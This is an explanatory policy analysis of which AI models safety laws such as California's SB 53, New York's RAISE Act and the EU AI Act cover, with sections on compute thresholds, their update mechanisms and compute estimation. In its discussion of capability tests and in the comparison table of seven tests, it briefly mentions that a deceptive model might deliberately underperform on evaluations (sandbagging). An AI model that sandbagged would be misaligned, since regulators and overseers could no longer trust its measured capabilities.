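# Which AI systems safety commitments cover, and what their developers must disclose

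## What a coverage definition does

Laws, public pledges and contracts on AI safety require AI developers to look for dangers in their systems and report what they find. Each of these instruments has a coverage definition, the wording that determines which AI models and companies it applies to. California set its definition in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same definitions, and the European Union had already set lower thresholds in its AI Act of 2024. Most of these definitions rest on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

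### A model for internal use only

If a company in San Francisco trains a large AI model, lets its engineers use it to write code and run experiments, and never sells it or shows it to anyone outside, must the company tell anybody about the model?

Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which models are covered and what their developers must disclose depend on training compute and the developer's revenue. The Act applies to "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train.

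If the company used less compute than that, and has never started on a bigger model, it owes California nothing under the Act.

If the company used more, it became a "frontier developer" as soon as training began, because the definition doesn't depend on release. It doesn't have to publish a report on the model until it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Only a few kinds of incident count, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. The company doesn't have to tell anyone outside about an undeployed model unless such an incident happens.

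If the company and its affiliates also took in more than 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that one incident involving the model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than a billion dollars of property. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, so the public can read the framework but may never learn that this particular model exists.

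New York goes a little further from 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement listing the developer's owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state. A state office publishes the list of companies that have filed, so the public can learn the developer's name, though still not the model's.

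### Four questions

The same four questions settle the matter under any law, pledge or contract:

1. Which model or system does it cover?
2. Which company does it bind?
3. Which event triggers the duty? It may be the start of training, a release, a major modification, an accident or simply a date in the calendar.
4. What must the company disclose, and to whom?

A company has to work through these separately for each duty in a law, which is easy to overlook. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine instruments by the think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), describes SB 53 as covering only models whose developers earn at least $500 million a year. That is right for the framework and the internal-use summaries, but wrong for incident reports and the basic public report at release (the "transparency report"), which every frontier developer must produce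 whatever its revenue. Only large frontier developers face the Act's civil penalties, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law without risking that fine.

Different parts of a statute can also cover different models. SB 53's reporting duties apply to frontier models, while its whistleblower protections apply to foundation models, a wider class with no compute threshold. An employee who assesses safety risks at a frontier developer can therefore be protected when reporting a catastrophic danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company need not report on that model.

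### The vocabulary

A model is the trained core of an AI product, a large set of numbers (the weights) that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A system is the model plus the software around it, such as a chat window, standing instructions, filters and perhaps a connection to a web browser. One model can run inside thousands of systems. The three state laws define their coverage in terms of models. They define a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations is a frontier model.

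A developer trains a model, and a deployer uses a model that someone else trained, as a bank does when it builds a customer-service assistant on a rented model. In EU law the developer is called the "provider". California and New York place duties on developers only, and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that buying an ordinary AI application does not automatically bring a business under the developer rules. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have bound auditors and the operators of large computing clusters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The state laws use the verb "deploy" differently, to mean that a developer makes its model available to a third party.

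A developer trains a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve the outputs. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as court decisions. In reinforcement learning, the developer lets the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. This can pass on much of the stronger model's ability with far less compute.

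All three state laws add the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the compute for the original training run, but none of their definitions mentions distillation. New York legislators removed a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS considered it a weakness that this tier would not have covered small, powerful models made by other techniques.

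Giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a company can leave a model with an outside testing firm for months without triggering the public report. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* extends this exception to research. Internal use is whatever the developer does with the model inside the company, though the state laws rely on the phrase without defining it.

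### Who writes the definition, and who can enforce it

Legislators write the definition in a statute, and they can bargain over it until a bill's last weeks in the legislature. Late amendments to SB 53, listed in a California State Assembly committee analysis, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the Act covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the Legislature, the first due by 1 January 2027. These early choices may be hard to undo. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's management of AI risk for years. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties of up to one million dollars per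 violation, and the New York Act creates no right for private persons to sue over violations.

Companies write voluntary commitments themselves or negotiate the wording with governments, and each company decides whether to sign. Twenty leading AI companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit. A company that breaks its commitments may damage its reputation, but the commitments themselves don't give regulators the power to fine it.

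SB 53 blurs this distinction. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The law then made it punishable for a large frontier developer to violate its own framework, and the Attorney General can now sue a company that does so. The company still writes the framework, including the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, which gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to prefer vagueness.

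The parties write a contract, and usually only they can enforce it. They can cover a single version of a model or every system built on that model, and they can demand documents that no statute mentions. However, SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from making a contract that stops its safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. A developer's contract with a federal body can override duties under SB 53, but only where the two strictly conflict.

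### Covering too much and covering too little

A coverage test stands in for what legislators care about, which here is danger. It can err by over-inclusion, covering a model that poses no serious danger, or by under-inclusion, leaving out a model that does. The ten models below are invented, and so is the information about which ones are dangerous, since nobody has it in practice.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Dangerous? | Line at 10^26 | Line at 10^25 |
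|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 10^26 | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| B | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | No | Covered (over-inclusion) | Covered (over-inclusion) |
| D | 1.2 × 10^26 | No | Covered (over-inclusion) | Covered (over-inclusion) |
| E | 8 × 10^25 | Yes | Missed (under-inclusion) | Covered |
| F | 5 × 10^25 | No | Left out | Covered (over-inclusion) |
| G | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Missed (under-inclusion) | Covered |
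| H | 1.5 × 10^25 | No | Left out | Covered (over-inclusion) |
| I (biology only) | 6 × 10^24 | Yes | Missed (under-inclusion) | Missed (under-inclusion) |
| J | 1 × 10^24 | No | Left out | Left out |

Each line misclassifies five of the ten models. The line at 10^26 misses three dangerous models and covers two harmless ones, while the line at 10^25 misses one and covers four. Choosing between them means deciding how many needless reports are worth requiring to avoid missing one dangerous model. Both lines miss Model I, and the state laws would probably not cover it at any compute level, since a model built only for biology is hardly "designed for generality of output". Newsom raised this concern when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that small, specialised models might turn out as dangerous as the large ones in the bill, or more so. The EU has a partial answer, because its AI Office can designate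 a model below the line if it knows about the model.

Model counts suggest that the position of the compute threshold matters a lot. CSIS reported that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outside estimates, and a model missing from the list may still be over the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study that Newsom commissioned after the veto, uses "frontier" in its everyday sense of the most capable models and gives eight examples from March 2025. Only one of the eight, Grok 3, is among Epoch's three models above 10^26 FLOP.

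California's legislators knowingly accepted some under-inclusion. They wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that those companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. That choice is defensible. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise policymakers to settle the goal before the number. But under a disclosure law, missing a dangerous model is harder to correct than covering a harmless one. Officials can see from a harmless model's reports that there is little of concern, but they receive no required reports on a model the law misses, so the agency's own files won't reveal the omission.

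### The main instruments

The three state laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the Illinois thresholds "materially identical" to the other two states', so a developer covered in one state will almost certainly be covered in the others if it has the necessary connection there. The laws take effect on different dates. California's Act has applied since 1 January 2026, the date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's Act on 6 July 2026, and according to Wilson Sonsini it takes effect in two stages.

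| Instrument | Coverage test | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Foundation model above 10^26 FLOP; more duties if group revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same lines; model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same lines; model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in Illinois | Most provisions 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
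| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Basic duties from 10^23 FLOP; upper tier from 10^25 FLOP or by designation | Enacted June 2024 |
| US executive order on government access before release | Companies that choose to take part | June 2026 |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies that signed | May 2024 |

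## Choosing the test for coverage and keeping it current

The three state laws and the upper tier of the EU AI Act all use training compute as their starting test for coverage. Legislators could instead have started from a model's cost, its capabilities, its developer's size, its number of users, an official's decision, or a comparison with the best model of the day. Each test would cover a different set of models. Each can also be applied at a different point in a model's life, and that timing limits the duties a law can attach to it. As Bommasani and colleagues observe, a law can hardly govern how a developer handles training data if the developer learns only after release that the law applies.

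### Seven tests compared

| Test | When it first gives an answer | Who can check the answer | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | The developer, or a cloud company that supplied the chips | Methods that the counting rules leave out |
| Training cost | Before training, from the budget | The developer and its auditors | Charging chips or failed runs to another project |
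| Measured capability | During training at the earliest, and more reliably afterwards | Anyone with enough access and skill to test the model | Choosing easy tests, or underperforming on purpose |
| Company revenue or research spending | At the end of each financial year | Auditors and tax authorities | Moving the model into a separate company, unless the law counts affiliates |
| Number of users | After release | Whoever runs the service | Counting accounts narrowly, or selling through resellers |
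| Official designation | Whenever officials know enough | The officials, and a court if the developer appeals | Withholding information, or lobbying |
| Comparison with the best model | Once rivals' models are known | Only someone who can see into several companies | Releasing a model just behind the leader |

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, ten thousand chips would need about a year to reach 10^26. A run of that size has to be planned, so the developer knows beforehand whether the model will reach the threshold. Training compute doesn't measure what data the model learned from or how many people will use it. The same total also means different things for different kinds of model,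 since models for text, images and other media use vastly different amounts of compute.

Outsiders have a harder time measuring compute. A cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model, but nobody can do this for a developer with its own data centre. Epoch AI finds candidates for its list of models above 10^25 FLOP partly by looking for models whose benchmark scores at least match those of the weaker models known to exceed that line. Legislators do the reverse, using compute as a stand-in for capability. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law can fail when each company alone decides whether the law covers it, and they cite an earlier New York AI rule that met with widespread "null compliance". To reduce this danger, the EU requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the test or is certain to, but SB 53 has no equivalent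 requirement.

A threshold based on training cost diverges over time from one based on training compute, because computing power per dollar doubles roughly every 2.1 years. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, assuming a rather optimistic rental price and excluding staff. On these figures, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and about twice that in 2026. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed cost threshold exempts larger models and a fixed compute threshold covers cheaper ones. Cost is also hard to compare between developers, because one may own its chips and another may rent them at a discount.

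Tests of capability come closer to what legislators care about. A laboratory can check whether a children's product meets the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead, but proving that a model can't help with a cyberattack is much harder. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change the result, and a failed attempt doesn't show that a better one would fail too. A company can also make a model do badly on purpose, and Heim and Koessler note that a deceptive model might do this by itself, which researchers call sandbagging. A coverage test based on capability is also circular, because the law must make developers test models it may not cover to find out which ones it does.

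A legislature could go further still and set the threshold for coverage at an estimated level of risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of US aviation rules, under which the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Aviation has a long record of flights and failures to estimate from, but AI has little comparable data, and the researchers consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to settle a decision alone. They would use the estimates to help decide where to set capability thresholds.

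The number of users measures how much damage a faulty or misused model could spread. The EU's Digital Services Act uses this test to place extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The AI Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users has a high impact on the market, which is one of several criteria the Commission weighs. But a user count misses internal use, such as that of the San Francisco company that keeps its model for its own engineers. It also works badly for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer may not know how many people run them.

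Official designation can cover a model that meets none of the numerical tests. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk after looking at its size, training data, benchmark results and users, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the tests don't cover. However, developers can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate their models.

The EU Act also compares models with the best existing ones, defining "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. Such a comparison never goes out of date, but it makes a developer's duties depend on what its rivals build. Suppose a law covers every model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. If that run used 2 × 10^27 FLOP,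 the threshold is 2 × 10^26, and a model at 5 × 10^26 is covered. If a rival then finishes a run of 2 × 10^28, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^27 and the smaller model is no longer covered, although it is as dangerous as before.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using training compute as the test, though they call it a "very crude proxy" for risk. They argue that more compute lowers a model's loss, the size of its errors on the prediction task it trains on. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, because people can misuse the model for worse things and will rely on it more heavily. None of these relationships is exact, and even three fairly strong correlations can leave a much weaker one between compute and risk. If each were 0.8, an invented figure, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the two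 would correlate at only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Their reasons for using training compute anyway are practical. A developer can calculate it easily before training starts, while there is still time to secure the weights against theft. Compute is also hard to reduce just to avoid coverage. A company can tune a model to fail a particular test and lose nothing, but with a given set of methods, it can't cut compute without getting a weaker model. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups.

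They argue that the cruder the test, the less burdensome and more reversible the duties it triggers should be. Compute is a crude measure, so crossing a compute line can reasonably require a developer to notify a regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and perhaps to take some precautions in the meantime. The test results should then decide which safeguards the developer has to keep. They compare this with US environmental regulation, where a contaminant above a set concentration triggers a full risk assessment and the concentration alone doesn't determine what happens next.

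The EU Act mostly fits the rule. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can try to avoid the heavier duties by showing that the model poses no systemic risk. California's SB 53 has no such exemption, so a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP remains a frontier model even if it turns out to be harmless. This is a smaller problem than it could be, because the law mostly requires disclosure, and a crude test can justify that kind of duty.

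Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of compute but reach a similar position. They advise against using it alone and think that, if legislators use it at all, it may work best as an easy first screen. They think a law's goal should determine its test, so a law meant to spare start-ups should use the size of the business, one meant to prevent misuse should use capability tests, and one concerned with large-scale disruption should use how widely people use the model. They concede that not all of these tests are ready, because nobody has settled which risk evaluations are trustworthy enough and developers often lack figures on downstream use.

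### Efficiency gains and inference-time computation

Critics reply that the link between compute and risk is weakening. In 2024, the AI researcher Sara Hooker questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler's paper is partly a response to her.

Much of the criticism concerns efficiency, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A capability that took 10^26 operations in the first year would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, well below the threshold in the state laws. Legislators could lower the threshold to keep up, but chips also get cheaper. Using Heim and Koessler's figures for cost and chip prices, a training run at the lowered threshold would cost about $3 million instead of $70 million, and a law written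 for a few giant companies would apply to university laboratories. If legislators leave the threshold unchanged, the law won't cover the cheaper models that reach the same capability. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma and don't claim to have solved it.

Work done after the main training run similarly weakens the link. Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 and 2024 that fine-tuning and other post-training methods can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while typically adding only about 1 per cent to the compute.

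Inference-time computation is the computing a model does each time it answers. A developer can often get better answers by allowing more of it, and none of it counts towards the training total. Two companies could train identical models with 5 × 10^25 operations, and one could allow its model a hundred times more computing per answer. Their products might differ greatly in capability, but both would get the same result on the compute test. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues described a growing shift of computing from training to inference. They also pointed to distillation and computer-generated training data, which make the training total harder to account for.

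Heim and Koessler offer a partial answer. Developers of large models can use better methods too, so a model trained with far more compute should stay ahead. They doubt that post-training will let a model jump ahead several generations, and they note that some of these methods work better on larger models. Regulators can also set the threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would, to allow for future improvements. Heim and Koessler foresaw that the main training run might matter less over time, but they expected any such change to be gradual.

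This answer suits legislators who want to watch the newest and least understood models, because the largest training runs will probably keep producing many of them. It fails if they want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger. Once a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone make a weapon, a later one trained with 10^25 may be able to as well, and a stronger model elsewhere doesn't make the later one safer. SB 53 is vulnerable to this problem because it defines catastrophic risk in fixed numbers of deaths and dollars.

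Researchers have proposed a measure called effective compute, which adjusts total training compute for better methods. It expresses a model's performance as the compute an older method would have needed to match it. Companies can use this measure internally, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it for now because experts don't agree on which performance measure to use or when to take it, and outsiders would need to see more of a company's trade secrets to check the result.

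### Regulating companies instead of models

Entity-based regulation would determine coverage by company instead of by model. A legislature would identify the companies at the frontier, perhaps by their revenue or spending on AI research, and regulate how each one runs its AI work as a whole.

There are good reasons for this approach. Many of the dangers depend on how a company behaves, such as whether it guards its weights, how it uses unreleased models, and who can stop a release. A company needs only one security programme and one channel for worried employees, however many models it has. Regulators would also avoid much of the argument over when a modified model becomes a new one. Research spending includes efficiency work and inference experiments as well as large training runs, so a company that turned to smaller, more efficient models would stay covered.

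Bommasani and colleagues consider generic company-level thresholds a poor fit for AI. They argue that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by conventional measures such as headcount. A threshold based on total size could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying AI out.

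These objections count heavily against headcount and total revenue, but less against spending on AI research, since a bank or carmaker with a small AI team wouldn't spend much on it. But a research-spending test would need a legal definition of AI research, and companies would have a strong incentive to classify their engineers as something else. It also wouldn't cover a small company that copied a powerful model cheaply.

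California combined the two approaches by adding a revenue threshold to its compute threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill written days before it passed, records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. Revenue is an odd measure of a young AI company, because one that has raised billions from investors but sold very little could train the world's largest model and still not be required to have a safety framework under California law.

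### From Executive Order 14110 to SB 53

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy with President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies training a model above it, or planning to, had to notify the federal government and report how they protected the model's weights and what they found in red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. By July 2024 nobody had officially reported a model above the threshold. Heim and Koessler describe the order as covering only models beyond the frontier of the time, whereas the EU's 10^25 threshold covered models at the frontier.

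For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. That would have covered the invented biology-only Model I, trained with 6 × 10^24 operations. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold suits such models. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models need, so a threshold low enough to be useful covers many more developers. Data quality matters much more to what these tools can do, and researchers know little about how the tools improve with scale.

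President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. SB 53 uses the same threshold and almost the same wording, including "integer or floating-point operations", but it has no separate threshold for biology.

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The committee's analysis mistakenly gives the first figure in operations "per second", which measures a computer's speed instead of the total work done in training. The same mistake in a statute would change its meaning.

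Newsom's warning about small, specialised models was an objection to this test. An earlier analysis by the same California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his demand that regulation "keep pace with the technology itself". Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10^26 threshold and replaced the model's cost with the company's revenue. It does no more than SB 1047 would have done to cover a small biological model, and it is harder to update. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models with power to change by regulation which models the law covered, whereas SB 53 leaves such changes to the Legislature. The better defence of SB 53 is that it requires much less of developers, so an error in its coverage matters less.

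### Ways to update a definition

Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the recommendations must aim for definitions that reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards. The Department could therefore recommend a different kind of test as well as a different threshold. Bommasani and colleagues argued that a law should be able to replace its metric, not merely adjust it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* credits the yearly review with some adaptability. But if the Legislature adopts a change and New York and Illinois don't follow, the three states will lose the common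 threshold that now makes compliance simpler.

A regulator with rulemaking power can act faster. Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for coverage and to update them regularly. Heim and Koessler thought the Secretary should check every couple of months whether the threshold needed changing, much more often than California's yearly cycle. But rules made by officials are easier to undo. Companies can lobby the agency or sue it, and a new administration can reverse its rules, as happened with Executive Order 14110 itself after less than fifteen months.

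The EU updates its test through delegated acts, which are rules that the European Commission makes under a power granted in the legislation. They take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold and add further indicators when developments such as better algorithms or "increased hardware efficiency" make this necessary. Heim and Koessler criticise the reference to hardware efficiency. Cheaper, faster chips make a model trained with 10^25 operations affordable to more companies, which is a reason to consider the burden of the law, but they don't make the model any more dangerous.

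A sunset clause makes a provision lapse on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. For a coverage test, this would force legislators to look at the number again, whereas after a yearly report they could choose not to. If they failed to agree, the definition would lapse, along with every duty that depends on it. The committee's summary of SB 53 lists no expiry date.

A statute could also set the threshold by formula, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, so that it would change without a new vote. Heim and Koessler would still let regulators override the formula, because no formula can account for what regulators learn about risk.

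None of these mechanisms determines whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include evidence that models just above it are harmless and improvements in society's defenses, such as using AI to repair software flaws before attackers find them. Regulators might also raise it because too many small developers have come under it, though Heim and Koessler point out that society then accepts more risk in return for less paperwork.

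### How many models a fixed line would cover

The forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030 comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published that May. The researchers first projected the largest training run of each year from investment in chips, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run. They then assumed that other models would spread out below it much as they had since 2010, and counted how many would land above the line. They worked through three scenarios:

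| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The counts are cumulative and cover only "notable" models, meaning those that are publicly known and stand out for performance, citations, cost, use or historical importance. They also include each large training run only once. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model because the company built R1 by training V3 further. The counts would be higher under a law that treated each released version separately.

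Epoch AI's median forecast was 10 models above the compute threshold by the start of 2026, but the public list that CSIS consulted in May 2026 had three. The forecast might have been too high. Developers might also have stopped publishing enough for outsiders to estimate their models' compute, and a model without an estimate can't be listed as above the threshold. The two explanations have very different consequences for a regulator, and only the developers' own figures could distinguish between them.

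If the median scenario is roughly right, a fixed line at 10^26 will fall further behind the frontier each year. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the line was Grok 3, in February 2025. In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year and is more than a thousand times above 10^26 by the start of 2030. The line would then be about as far behind the frontier as 10^23 was in 2025. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 but classed only 156 of them as notable, so the true number of models above 10^26 in 2030 could be well over 235.

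Crossing the threshold would also cost less. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 2.1 years, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $11 million by the start of 2030. In California, many small developers would then have to produce transparency and incident reports. The revenue test would still exempt them from the heavier duties, but it wouldn't exempt a large retailer or bank that spent $11 million on its own foundation model, because the test includes revenue from all of a company's businesses. That company would have to publish a frontier AI framework for a model a thousand times smaller than the leader's.

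A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models manageable. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. But a threshold of one tenth would also exclude models trained with a hundred times more compute than the threshold of 10^26 operations that California chose in 2025.

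## Measuring training compute, and counting modified and derived models

A developer has to count the operations used to train its model to know whether the total is above 10^26. The California and New York definitions don't explain how. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two methods. The guidelines interpret the EU AI Act and don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers can use the same arithmetic for any law's compute threshold.

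### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights. Tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on, often a short word or part of a longer one. The factor of 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter for each token to produce an output and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Tokens count each time the model processes them, so the Commission treats 61 billion tokens processed 164 times as about 10 trillion.

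The Commission gives this formula for some "dense" language models, which use every parameter on every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, the same reasoning implies counting only the active parameters, since the idle ones add almost no arithmetic.

Take an invented model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters, trained on 4 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

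That is just below the threshold in the state laws. If the developer then spends 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. It was already far above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose the developer did its pre-training, the long first stage of training, on 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 45 days. The Commission's own worked example uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for this chip and a utilisation of 50 per cent:

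50,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 × (45 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 9.6 × 10^25

The developer can check utilisation in its logs, but an outsider has to guess it. At 40 per cent, training compute would be 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. At 55 per cent, it would be 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold before counting any reinforcement learning.

The Commission accepts an estimate the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent, if the developer records its assumptions. The California and New York definitions include no such margin. A developer whose true compute could be 30 per cent above its estimate should therefore start treating its model as covered when the estimate reaches about 7.7 × 10^25 operations.

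Heim and Koessler think the exact method isn't critical, because the compute used in large training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 10 per cent difference equals less than a month of growth. That is reasonable for a regulator watching the whole industry, but it doesn't help the developer in the example, whose duties depend on a difference of a few per cent.

California's SB 53 also counts compute that a developer plans to use. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a person who has started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. The developer in the example was therefore a frontier developer from the first day of pre-training if it already planned the reinforcement learning. If it originally planned to stop at 9.6 × 10^25, it became one only after it changed that plan. The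 Commission similarly expects developers to estimate the total before pre-training and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life.

### What counts towards the total

SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and any "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act uses the same words.

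The Commission is more specific. Its general rule for the 10^25 threshold is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it lists examples of what to include and what to leave out.

| Computation | European Commission, for the 10^25 threshold | California and New York definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic (computer-made) training data, including data later discarded | Counts | Not mentioned |
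| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Training the models whose weights the developer merged or reused | Counts | Unclear |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
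| Safety tests and other evaluations | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

The compute used to generate synthetic data can determine whether a model is covered. Suppose that, before pre-training, the developer in the example had an older model of the same size generate 10^13 tokens and kept only the best tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so this took 8 × 10^24 operations. The Commission would count all of them, because the developer had to generate the bad samples to find the good ones. The total would then be 1.04 × 10^26 without any reinforcement learning. In California, whether these operations count depends on whether "computing for the original training run" includes preparing the data. The ordinary meaning of "training run" suggests that it doesn't, but a state lawyer could argue that the developer made the data solely for that run.

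The Commission does not count a failed training run if the developer starts again from nothing. If the developer resumes from a saved copy, the compute used up to that copy counts because it contributed to the finished model. When a developer merges two separately trained models by averaging their weights, the compute for both counts. If each took 6 × 10^25 operations, the merged model's total under the guidelines is 1.2 × 10^26.

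Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training compute. They argued that research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training, that fine-tuning adds little compute, and that developers would have to recalculate the total every time anyone fine-tuned the model. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest ratio of fine-tuning to pre-training compute they knew of was about 14 per cent. Their rule would be simpler, but it would leave the example model outside the state laws and reward developers for moving work from pre-training into reinforcement learning. For a law with a single fixed threshold, it is better to count both pre-training and later training, as the legislators did.

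### When one company modifies another's model

A developer that keeps training its own model stays responsible for it. Under the Commission's guidelines, everything the developer does to the model after pre-training begins is part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. Responsibility is less clear when a second company trains the model further.

The Commission treats the second company as the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, trained with 1.06 × 10^26 operations, that threshold is about 3.5 × 10^25. A company that fine-tuned the model with 10^25 operations would not become the provider of the modified version, but one that used 4 × 10^25 would.

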